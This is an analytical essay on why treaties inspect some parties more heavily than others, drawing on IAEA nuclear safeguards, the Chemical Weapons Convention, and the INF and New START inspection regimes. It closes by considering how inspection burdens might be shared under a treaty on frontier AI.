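# Unequal Inspection and Reporting Duties in Treaties, and What They Imply for an AI Treaty

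## Why treaties inspect some parties more than others

Many treaties that ban or limit something dangerous set up inspections, but inspectors seldom treat every party alike. Civil plutonium is a clear example. Plutonium separated from spent reactor fuel can be used in fresh fuel or in a bomb, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civil nuclear activity, closely monitors the places that store it. In Japan, the IAEA has a right to do this. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, explains that Japan accepts IAEA inspection of all nuclear material in the country, including the 9.9 tonnes of separated plutonium held there at the end of 2025.

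The IAEA inspects facilities in the United Kingdom because the British government has offered to let it. Under the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), the UK gives the agency a list of civil facilities, the agency picks ("designates") some of them, and only those receive the full set of checks. The UK may remove a facility from the list at any time for national security reasons, provided it gives notice.

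One of the British stores is the Sellafield Product and Residue Store in north-west England. The UK's own regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), inspected the store's accounts in February 2025. According to ONR's *Sellafield* (2025), the IAEA had not yet finished designating the store, and IAEA measures would cover its contents only after that. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* links the designation to a neighbouring plant that should start operating in 2028.

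The IAEA carried out 31 inspections at four designated UK facilities in 2025, and Liou writes in *Legally bound*, an explainer for the IAEA, that the agency applies its checks to large amounts of plutonium there. About 21.7 tonnes of the plutonium in Britain belongs to Japan, left over from contracts to reprocess Japanese fuel. The IAEA would have a right to inspect this plutonium in Japan, but in Britain the agency's access depends on the British offer. A Japanese campaign group reports, in CNIC's *Status of Safeguards for Japanese Plutonium Stored in the UK and France*, that the Japanese government was "not in a position to answer" a question about how inspection worked in Britain after the UK left the European Union.

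### The vocabulary of verification

Verification is how parties to a treaty establish whether the others are complying. The IAEA calls its own verification measures "safeguards". Verification normally starts with a declaration, a party's formal report of the materials, sites or activities the treaty covers. Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find.

Measured stocks rarely match the books exactly. At Japan's reprocessing plants, where the books showed nearly 3.8 tonnes of plutonium, the measured stock in 2025 was 3.2 kilograms short. Japan's Cabinet Office notes that such gaps can come from measurement error or from powder and liquid that cling to equipment. An inspector has to decide whether that explanation is good enough. Here the IAEA found no sign of diversion, and in June 2026 it concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use.

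A state's declaration can be accurate and still omit a whole site. Iraq, a party to the nuclear treaty, exploited this before the 1990s, when inspectors went only to places it had declared, according to a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. The IAEA therefore now checks whether declarations are complete as well as correct. Many states have also signed an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more information and access to look for undeclared activity.

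Inspections come in two main types. Routine inspections, such as the 31 British visits, are scheduled or randomly selected and imply no suspicion. A challenge inspection happens when another party alleges a violation. A government can receive routine inspectors without political embarrassment, but a challenge is an accusation in front of the other parties.

Managed access is inspection under rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a host facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover displays and log off computers before the inspectors come in. Under a milder rule in the British nuclear agreement, the UK can require the IAEA to read sensitive design documents on British premises without taking copies.

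Inspection intensity means how often, how deeply and with how little warning inspectors may look. A tier is a group of parties or sites that carry the same inspection and reporting duties. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) runs a small tiered system inside the UK. Operators of the large nuclear sites file monthly reports on changes in their stock of nuclear material, while the more than 130 universities, research centres and small firms that hold a little of it can apply for lighter reporting duties.

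### The inspectors, and the treaty that divides its parties

The IAEA collects states' nuclear accounts, sends inspectors to check them, and uses seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported nearly 3,000 field verifications during 2025, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked (*IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). The IAEA sends its findings to its Board of Governors, a group of member states that can report a state to the UN Security Council.

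The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does the corresponding work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. The Convention bans chemical weapons for all its parties, including the United States and Russia. OPCW inspectors watched states destroy their declared stockpiles until 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its own. They also inspect the civil chemical industry, with stricter rules for the more dangerous chemicals on a set of lists called schedules.

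The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, sorts its parties into two classes instead of applying one common rule. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, a definition that only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet. Liou counts 186 other parties, all non-nuclear-weapon states. These promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and each must conclude an agreement that opens all its peaceful nuclear material to IAEA inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty does not oblige them to admit inspectors. They made separate, voluntary offers to accept inspection. According to its preamble, the British offer was meant to show other states that inspection would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

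The NPT separates the two classes of states by a fixed date, so nothing a state does later can change its class. If Japan doubled its plutonium stock, it would still be in the same class as states with no reactors. India and Pakistan, which tested weapons after 1967, could join only by giving up their weapons.

### Four grounds for unequal burdens

Treaty-makers have used four grounds for asking more of some parties than of others:

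- Legal status, as when the NPT gives the IAEA a right to inspect Japan's plutonium and leaves the UK's to a British offer.
- The amount or hazard of what a party holds: some 100 states, most of them with little or no nuclear material, have a small quantities protocol, which the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* lists as an addition to the ordinary agreement and which suspends most of its inspection provisions.
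- The capacity to comply, as when the Paris Agreement on climate change allows flexibility in reporting to developing countries that need it.
- The choice of inspector, as when Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to inspect each other through a joint agency, ABACC, alongside the IAEA.

The reasons for unequal inspection can point the same way. A university laboratory in Britain holds little nuclear material and has few staff to count it, and both are reasons for lighter reporting. The reasons can also conflict. At the end of 2024 the UK held 140.9 tonnes of separated plutonium and Japan held 8.6. A treaty that based inspections on the amount held would send far more inspectors to Britain, but the NPT bases them on nuclear-weapon status, so the IAEA has stronger rights in Japan.

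The pattern holds beyond that pair. Nine countries agreed in the 1990s to publish their civil plutonium holdings, and the Cabinet Office has compiled their latest figures. At the end of 2024, France held 113.7 tonnes, Russia 66.1 and the United States 49.4. These three and Britain, all nuclear-weapon states, hold about 98% of the separated plutonium in the published figures, and Japan holds nearly all the rest. China, the fifth nuclear-weapon state, is listed as "unreported", which illustrates how much a voluntary declaration depends on the party's goodwill.

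### Where an AI treaty would differ

No treaty yet sends inspectors to the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, though researchers have proposed several that would. Most of these proposals rely on compute, the processing capacity used to train or run AI systems. Training adjusts a model through a vast number of small calculations, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

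A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A model therefore stops being a frontier model when better models overtake it, even if the model itself hasn't changed. If a treaty based a tier on this definition, the tier's membership would change over time, unlike that of the NPT's two classes.

The larger difference is which states would be inspected most closely. The NPT places the strictest inspections on states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI treaty that based inspection on capability would place them on the states with the most advanced AI, at present mainly the United States and China.

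The NPT inspects states without nuclear weapons more heavily because its inspectors are looking for a civil programme that is turning into a first bomb. A state that may lawfully keep bombs has no such step to conceal, and inspecting its civil plutonium can establish only that the material has stayed civil so far. Whether an AI treaty should copy this arrangement depends on the treaty's purpose. If the aim were to keep frontier models out of new hands, the NPT would be a reasonable template, with inspectors concentrating on the countries that do not yet have them. If the worry is what the most capable systems might do wherever they are, including in the hands of their makers, then light inspection of the leading countries would not address it. Much of the disagreement over nuclear precedents for AI arises because writers have different dangers in mind.

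### Six positions and the questions that divide them

There are six main positions on how a treaty should share the burden. In their holders' terms:

- The leading powers should face lighter inspection, since they will not join on other terms and since inspecting a state that may lawfully have the weapon prevents very little.
- Every party should face the same inspection, since governments resent rules that spare their rivals and since an exempt state is a place where a violation can hide.
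- Inspection should follow nuclear material, so that inspectors spend their time where there is enough of it to make a weapon, whichever state that is.
- Inspection should follow industrial hazard, so that a plant able to turn out a weapon agent at short notice gets more visits than one that could not.
- Richer and larger states should report more, because they contribute more to the problem and can afford the accounting, while poorer states need time to build it up.
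- Regional bodies should do much of the inspecting, because neighbours know each other's industries and have the most to fear from each other's cheating.

Some of these explanations are compatible. A regional body can set the number of its visits by how much nuclear material a state holds, and a rule based on material can count as equal treatment if it applies to every state that holds any. But the explanations conflict on four questions.

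Critics and defenders of unequal inspection disagree about whether it drives states away. Defenders of equal treatment expect the states that face more inspection to refuse to join, or to join and then resist further duties. Defenders of lighter inspection for the great powers reply that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is plainly unequal, yet is among the most widely joined treaties. They suspect that equal terms would have kept the great powers out.

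Light inspection may miss violations, which is a problem for any proposal to relax the rules for some group, whether that group is strong, poor or thought harmless. But full inspection can miss them too. Iraq was among the fully inspected states and still hid its programme, and sending more inspectors to its declared sites would not have found the undeclared ones.

Scaling inspection to material or hazard requires something to measure. Plutonium can be weighed, and a kilogram of it will be as dangerous next year as it is now. Compute can be counted too, but as training methods improve, developers need fewer FLOP to reach a given capability, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Even if basing inspection on AI capability would be fair, it may not be possible to measure capability well enough to do so.

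It is unclear whether the leading AI states would accept the heaviest share of inspection. The NPT is a discouraging precedent, since the five states with the most to inspect wrote or accepted a treaty that left their own inspection to their discretion. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more encouraging, because the United States and Russia, which had the largest declared stockpiles, agreed to let international inspectors watch them destroy all of those weapons. But their armed forces had largely stopped valuing chemical weapons, and neither the United States nor China sees frontier AI that way.

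## Lighter inspection for the recognised nuclear powers

Defenders of light inspection for the five nuclear-weapon states start from the bargaining of the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT, and neither would let foreign officials trace plutonium through an industry that also supplied its warheads. Defenders argue that the only alternative to an unequal treaty was no treaty, and that an unequal one was well worth having because it kept nearly every other state from building a bomb.

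China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still makes a similar argument in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). It says that weapon states face different threats and should therefore open up gradually and by choice, and that disclosing some states' sensitive information can itself harm non-proliferation. The second point has some merit. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, and one who had watched a weapon state handle military plutonium would take home knowledge that the NPT exists to contain. That is a reason to keep inspectors out of weapons plants, but it has little bearing on civil power reactors.

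Defenders of lighter inspection also expect inspectors to find very little in the nuclear powers. Under the IAEA's model agreement for non-weapon states, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), inspectors are meant to detect in good time the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, roughly enough for a bomb, and to deter diversion by the risk of early detection. France could move a tonne of civil plutonium to its weapons laboratories without breaching the NPT, so inspectors there would at most discover a lawful transfer.

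This holds only while the NPT leaves weapon states free to make more bomb material. Diplomats have for decades discussed a fissile material cut-off treaty, which would ban new production for weapons. China's ministry wants one that is non-discriminatory and internationally verifiable. Under such a treaty, inspectors would have the same reason to visit an enrichment plant in China as one in Germany.

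Inspectors are also scarce. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, or about two visits each, according to the Egyptian news outlet Sada Elbalad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. The article also quotes the head of the IAEA's safeguards department on the agency's limited resources. More than half of the world's power reactors are in the five weapon states. To inspect them all routinely, the IAEA would have to hire many more people or pull inspectors out of countries where a diversion would be a violation.

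### What a comprehensive agreement obliges a state to do

Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which negotiates every one from the same model, INFCIRC/153. The state accepts inspection of all its uranium, thorium and plutonium in peaceful use, on its territory or anywhere else it controls them. Full inspection starts when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so it does not cover mines and ore mills. A state can ask the agency to exempt small amounts, including up to a kilogram of plutonium.

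The agreement lasts as long as the state stays in the NPT. Inspection of a batch of nuclear material ends when the IAEA determines that the state has used it up or diluted it past recovery, or when another country takes responsibility for it. The only military exception lets a state withdraw material for a use other than explosives, such as fuel for a submarine reactor, if it tells the IAEA how much it is taking, promises to make no weapon from it and puts it back under inspection when it returns to peaceful use. This exception may soon matter more. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) notes that South Korea and the United States agreed in October 2025 that South Korea would acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

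Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, the state sends the IAEA an initial inventory of all the nuclear material the agreement covers. It also sends design information for each plant: the layout, the capacity, the flow of material and how the operator plans to measure it. Under the 1976 rules, a state could submit this information for a new plant as late as 180 days before nuclear material entered it. The IAEA tightened the rule in the early 1990s, according to the Arms Control Association, and now asks for the design as soon as a government decides to build.

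The state then divides its plants into "material balance areas", zones small enough for the operator to measure everything that goes in and comes out. For each zone, it must report each month's changes within 30 days of the month's end, and the results of each physical stocktake within 30 days of the stocktake. If it believes it has lost more than an agreed amount, it must report that without delay. The IAEA checks these reports against its own measurements and calculates how much material is unaccounted for in each zone, with a margin of error. The 3.2-kilogram gap at Japan's reprocessing plants is a figure of this kind.

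Access follows from the reports, in three forms:

- In an ad hoc inspection, the IAEA checks the first inventory and may go anywhere that the inventory indicates nuclear material.
- In a routine inspection, inspectors may visit only the "strategic points" agreed in advance for each plant, where they examine records, measure material and check cameras and seals.
- In a special inspection, the IAEA may seek access to other places because it finds the state's information inadequate, but it needs the state's agreement.

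If the state refuses a special inspection, the IAEA's Board of Governors can declare access essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it at once. A state may also turn down individual inspectors, though the Board can take up repeated refusals. So even the heavier of the two regimes leaves the host a good deal of control. To protect industry, the model requires inspectors to avoid hampering a state's economic development, guard its commercial secrets and keep routine inspections to the minimum the task requires.

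The additional protocol, which the IAEA opened to states in 1997, widens this access. A state that adopts the standard version also reports research that involves no nuclear material, its uranium mines, and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice, visit other locations to resolve questions, and take environmental samples, such as swabs that may pick up traces of undeclared enrichment.

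### How a voluntary offer works

A voluntary offer agreement uses many of the same inspection methods, but it begins, as in the British case, with the weapon state's own list of eligible facilities. The American list includes all facilities except those "with direct national security significance", a phrase the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quotes in *International Safeguards*. The UK has a similar rule. China has instead submitted particular plants, 30 so far.

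The IAEA is not required to select every facility on the list, whereas under a comprehensive agreement it has the right and the obligation to ensure that inspection covers all the state's peaceful nuclear material. In the United States, the operator of a selected plant fills in a long questionnaire about the building and its flows of material, and the agency writes a "facility attachment" that sets out how inspection will work there. The agency usually announces its visits, and an NRC employee accompanies the inspectors where possible. The American agreement also provides for managed access, which allows the government to conceal or exclude any process or proprietary information it considers sensitive, provided that the operator makes a reasonable effort to supply the needed data another way.

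A host can withdraw material from inspection as well as take a facility off the list, as Britain may. A non-weapon state that withdraws uranium to fuel a submarine must promise not to make a weapon from it. The NPT requires no such promise from a weapon state, although a weapon state may have given one to the country that supplied the material.

The right to withdraw material from safeguards affects what the IAEA can conclude. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the agency's finding that material in the five weapon states' selected facilities "remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for". The IAEA found no sign of undeclared withdrawals. Two years earlier, it had also said that nothing was withdrawn from the selected facilities in France, Russia or the UK, according to Hiroshima for Global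 Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024). It gave no such assurance for China or the United States, so one or both may have withdrawn material.

Sada Elbalad reports that for 2025 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use for 75 states with comprehensive agreements. For another 95, it could conclude this only for declared material, either because it had not finished looking for undeclared activity or because the state had no additional protocol. The finding for France, by contrast, concerns three plants.

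### From one speech in 1967 to five agreements

The offers grew out of a commercial worry among industrial countries without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Japan. During the NPT negotiations, they feared that inspectors would slow their plants and take trade secrets while American and British competitors went uninspected. On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would accept IAEA inspection of its own nuclear activities, except those with direct national security significance, once inspection under the treaty began. According to the NRC, the American offer had the same purpose that the British preamble states, and was also meant to encourage other states to join the treaty.

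Britain made a similar promise two days later. The promises took years to become agreements. The American text went to the IAEA's Board in September 1976 and to the US Senate in February 1978. The Senate approved it unanimously, with some stated understandings, in July 1980. By then the British agreement was in force. France's followed in 1981, the Soviet Union's in 1985 and China's in 1989.

France and China accepted some inspection years before they joined the NPT in 1992. That weakens the claim that weapon states would tolerate inspectors only as a reluctant concession within a bargain. The Senate's unanimous vote also weakens it. American politicians had no great objection to inspectors in civil plants, provided that the government could keep them away from anything connected with weapons. The vote does not show whether the Senate would also have given up the right of withdrawal.

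The current position, as the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace compiled it from IAEA and national reports, looks like this:

| State | Agreement in force | What the state offers | Facilities under IAEA safeguards, 2024 | Inspectors' access under the additional protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1989 | 30 facilities | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | None |
| France | 1981 | 17 facilities | 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant, 1 fuel plant | Limited |
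| Russia | 1985 | A list of its own choosing | 1 store | None |
| United Kingdom | 1978, replaced after it left the EU | All civil facilities, with security exclusions | 1 enrichment plant, 2 stores | Limited |
| United States | 1980 | All civil facilities, with security exclusions | 1 store | Close to the standard version |

These are ten facilities in all, against more than 1,400 facilities and other locations worldwide, and the types are the same as in 2022. They include just one power reactor. The IAEA has mostly picked enrichment plants and stores, which fits an instruction in its model agreement to concentrate on the stages where material is closest to use in a weapon. (Britain's regulator counted four designated facilities in 2025, one more than the IAEA's list for 2024.)

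The American row fits the original purpose of the offers least well, because inspecting one storage site does little to show that a country's companies bear the same burden as their foreign rivals. But the United States has offered nearly all its civil facilities, and the IAEA chose to inspect a single store. Britain is in much the same position. In both countries, inspection is light more because of how the agency allocates its inspectors' time than because of any refusal by the host. China offers less, with a chosen list of 30 facilities and a protocol that gives inspectors no additional access.

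The five additional protocols also differ because each state negotiated its own. The United States accepted access provisions similar to the standard version's and was the first weapon state to host a visit under them. France and the UK accepted a narrower version. China's protocol was the first of the five to enter into force, in 2002, but China and Russia agreed only to supply information. In mid-2025 the IAEA counted 144 states with additional protocols in force. Of these, 138 had comprehensive agreements, and the other six were the five weapon states and India.

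A weapon state may lawfully have undeclared nuclear work, so the information it reports is more useful for what it shows about other countries. If a weapon state reports that it has exported equipment for an enrichment plant and the buyer has not reported the purchase, the IAEA can ask the buyer why.

### One batch of plutonium in three countries

Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 100 kilograms of plutonium from spent fuel in March. If the plant is in Japan, the government must report the new plutonium to the IAEA by the end of April under the model terms. The agency already has the plant's design, and its inspectors may measure the plutonium at the agreed points, seal it and monitor it with cameras. They check it again at each stocktake. Taking the plutonium out for a bomb would break both Japan's agreement with the IAEA and the NPT. If the IAEA could no longer verify that the plutonium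 was still there, its Board could report Japan to the Security Council.

In France the plant would be La Hague, on the Normandy coast. The EU's Euratom inspectors cover all French civil material, so the operator has to account to them for the batch. The IAEA may also check it, because it selected La Hague from the French list, but it could drop the plant next year if it needed the inspectors elsewhere. France, unlike Japan, could move the batch into its weapons programme without breaching the NPT, though it might breach a contract if the spent fuel had come from a foreign customer.

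The IAEA made ten visits to France in 2024, totalling 61 person-days, or about three months of weekday work for one inspector. Those visits had to cover the La Hague plant, an enrichment plant and a plant at Marcoule that makes fuel containing plutonium. A country with three such plants and a comprehensive agreement could expect far more inspection, because the limit on inspectors' time under such an agreement rises with the amount of plutonium passing through the plants.

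Britain closed its last reprocessing plant in 2022, so the equivalent batch would now be in a store at Sellafield. The operator would account for it every month to the national regulator, and IAEA inspectors would check it only if the agency had designated that store. The regulator reported 37 IAEA inspections in the UK in 2024, nearly four times the French number, although the two countries may not count visits in the same way. The UK number may be higher because Euratom stopped inspecting there when Britain left the European Union, leaving the IAEA as the only international inspectorate.

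### India, Israel and Pakistan

India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have a third kind of arrangement, an item-specific agreement, which covers only the plants, material and equipment that it names. Israel's and Pakistan's agreements follow an IAEA model from the 1960s that predates the treaty, and India has a tailored version. The old model is stricter than the NPT's in one respect, because the state promises not to use the listed items for any military purpose, including submarine fuel. Its weakness is that it leaves unlisted items uninspected. For example, where a reprocessing plant handles both inspected and uninspected fuel, the model lets the state and the IAEA agree to confine inspectors to the fuel store until some of the inspected fuel moves into the rest of the plant. For 2024, the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace lists 16 facilities in India, ten in Pakistan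 and one research reactor in Israel. The IAEA found that all these items had stayed in peaceful use, but the finding does not cover Dimona, the Israeli reactor where outside analysts believe the country made plutonium for bombs. India also has an additional protocol, which requires it to supply information but gives inspectors no extra access.

### Are the offers symbolic?

Critics can point out that the IAEA inspects ten sites in countries that between them have hundreds, that the hosts can withdraw what they have offered, and that the agency's yearly finding already allows for such withdrawals. The non-aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, called again in 2025 for the weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards, which suggests they don't consider the offers sufficient.

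Defenders reply that the offers have practical uses. Their best example is a new Chinese demonstration reactor cooled by high-temperature gas. The IAEA selected it for inspection, and according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs the two sides worked out together how to inspect it. Most reactors burn fuel in large assemblies that an inspector can count, but this one burns hundreds of thousands of spheres about the size of a billiard ball, which move through the core while it runs. If a non-weapon state later buys a reactor of this type, the IAEA will have an inspection method it has already tried.

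Training is a weaker example. China's atomic energy authority and the IAEA run a joint centre that teaches nuclear accounting and inspection, and at working plants in weapon states inspectors can practise on equipment that few other countries have. But a training centre doesn't need a voluntary offer, and inspectors can learn the same skills at Japan's reprocessing and enrichment plants while doing inspections that the NPT requires.

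The most substantial part of the reply concerns the large plutonium stocks. Four of the ten sites are stores, and the IAEA chose two of them in Britain, which has the largest published stock. Checks there give some assurance to Japan, which has plutonium stored in Britain, and to anyone worried about theft, since a missing container is dangerous whichever country it came from. They cannot stop the British government from using its own plutonium for weapons, but they make it harder to do so unnoticed.

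Offers also save inspectors work elsewhere. Liou notes that when a weapon state ships nuclear material to a non-weapon state, the IAEA can verify and seal it more efficiently before it leaves. Marcoule has made plutonium fuel for Japanese power stations, and inspectors who can measure that fuel in the factory only have to check the seal when it reaches Japan.

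## The same inspection for every party

Governments that want one standard would object to the voluntary offers even if the IAEA inspected a hundred sites in the weapon states instead of ten, because those states would still decide which sites to list and when to withdraw them. The non-aligned states make this objection most often, and they argue that a government that exempts itself has little standing to ask others for more access. When inspectors find something suspicious in a country under full inspection, its leaders can dismiss the finding as the work of powers that would never accept the same inspection, and other governments may partly agree.

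Equal inspection also gives each side leverage over the other. If one side keeps an inspection team waiting at the gate, the other can do the same to the next team it receives. A leader who has to defend foreign inspectors to his own generals can point to what his inspectors see abroad.

A state exempt from inspection could hide a violation. This matters little under the NPT, which lets France keep its bombs, but much more under a treaty that limits every party. If such a treaty covers missiles, the party with the most missiles can cheat on the largest scale, and inspecting it less would make the most serious violation the hardest to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in 1987, when they negotiated a ban on a whole class of missiles.

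### Monitors in Votkinsk and Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. That March, the Americans had proposed inspections at "any time and place". The National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records of the talks, notes that the Americans were surprised when the Soviets accepted. In April, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more extensive inspections than Washington was prepared for.

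By August the Americans were cutting their own demands. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reports officials' explanation that a total ban would be easier to police than the earlier plan, which let each side keep 100 warheads, and that fewer inspections would give Soviet visitors fewer chances to spy. For years Washington had demanded tough inspections and the Soviets had always refused. Once the Soviets agreed, American officials had to consider what hosting inspectors would be like.

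The August plan dropped the idea of resident monitors at missile factories, but the final treaty included them because of one Soviet plant. Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the permitted SS-25, which had a very similar first stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 Americans could live outside the plant and watch its gates around the clock for up to 13 years, but they could not go inside. They could weigh and measure railcars large enough to carry a banned missile and scan the missile in its canister. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres. The Americans could also have a canister opened and look inside eight times a year.

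The United States had no plant that made lookalikes, but it chose the Hercules rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, for monitoring "for reasons of reciprocity". Soviet monitors settled there in July 1988, on the same day as the Americans at Votkinsk. The plant had made motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and for more than a year the Soviet team had to check the outgoing ones by eye, using a tape and a measuring rod for the larger loads. Both sides would lose the right to monitor if, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling lookalikes.

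So the Soviet inspectors in Utah had little to detect, but their post had political value, which the Soviets used. Another chapter of the same history, on the Federation of American Scientists site, records that Soviet officials at Votkinsk frequently raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah. The American commanders often flew to Magna to see for themselves how the inspectors were treated.

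The treaty's other inspections were equal in a different way, as figures to June 1994 in the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) show:

| Type of inspection | By the US | By the Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (checking the opening declarations) | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination (watching missiles destroyed) | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out (confirming that a site has stopped missile work) | 100 | 27 |
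| Quota (short-notice visits to formerly declared sites) | 105 | 105 |

The quota was 20 visits a year for three years and then 15, a total of 105 by June 1994, so both sides had used their full quotas. The baseline and close-out figures differ because those inspections depended on the number of declared sites, and the Soviet Union presumably had more. It destroyed 1,846 missiles, while the United States destroyed 846. The same rule therefore put a much heavier burden on the Soviet Union.

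The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, although the treaty's missile ban had no end date. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile. By then, neither side had inspected the other under the treaty for 18 years.

### New START's quotas and their end

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones. The earlier START I treaty allowed 28 a year across 70 sites, while New START covered 35 sites in Russia. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, then the top American military officer, as saying that New START allowed almost twice as many inspections per site. That is true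 only if each visit to a deployed base counts as two, because it gathered what had previously taken two visits. If every visit counts once, the annual rate rose from 0.4 inspections per site to about 0.5.

Both governments used their quotas. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, a tally from October of that year, lists 14 American inspections and 12 Russian ones, with four months left in the treaty year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that when the Russians declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one about a day later.

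The two sides stopped inspections by agreement in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia formally suspended American visits, saying the United States was obstructing Russian inspectors, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. President Vladimir Putin suspended the whole treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States then withheld its data and barred Russian inspectors. NTI's *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from an American non-profit group, notes that without visits to Russian bases the United States could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. Satellites can count silos, but only inspectors can count the warheads on a missile. The American assessment for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, was that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number for part of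 the year.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Reciprocity encouraged both sides to inspect, but it also gave each a reason to stop when the other did. States that the IAEA inspects under the NPT have no such leverage, because they do not inspect the agency in return.

A successor would probably have to include China, which refuses to negotiate limits because its arsenal is much smaller, at about 600 warheads against more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. Equal inspection could well put China at a greater disadvantage, since 18 visits a year would expose a larger share of its small force and help an enemy target it. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks when they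 met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Agreeing on that need is a much smaller step than agreeing to admit one another's inspectors.

### Three inspections or seven

A generation before Votkinsk, Soviet leaders treated even a handful of inspections as a threat. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send teams to the sites of unexplained tremors. According to a chronology in Time, Moscow offered three inspections in August 1960, while the Americans suggested 20. Fifteen months later the Soviets withdrew the offer, saying the West wanted only to send in "NATO spies".

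Nikita Khrushchev revived the offer in December 1962. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had privately agreed to between two and four inspections a year, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Dean denied it. In a letter reproduced in Dean (1963), *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, he said he had asked for one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. That meant 12 a year if Soviet scientists were right that there were no more than 60 such tremors, and up to 20 if there were 100. Better instruments might reduce the number to eight or ten. Dean also argued that a quota of three inspections would in practice allow only one, because the Americans would never dare to use the last, and each use would start a quarrel about the rest.

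In February 1963 Washington lowered its demand to seven inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. Dean's formula complicates this a little, since it tied inspections to a count of tremors, but somebody still had to choose the ratio of one in five. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three. In August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

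Soviet military planners relied on secrecy far more than American ones did, so the Soviet Union would have given up more than the United States under an equal inspection quota. The dispute over the number of inspections obscured this difference.

### A network that watches everyone

Later negotiators avoided some of this by relying on instruments. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and its organisation in Vienna monitors for them with a worldwide network. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, gives the network's size as 337 facilities and also proposes an inspectorate for AI. A seismometer in Kazakhstan picks up tremors from China and Russia alike, whatever their status under the NPT. It reveals little else about either country, which makes equal treatment easier to accept.

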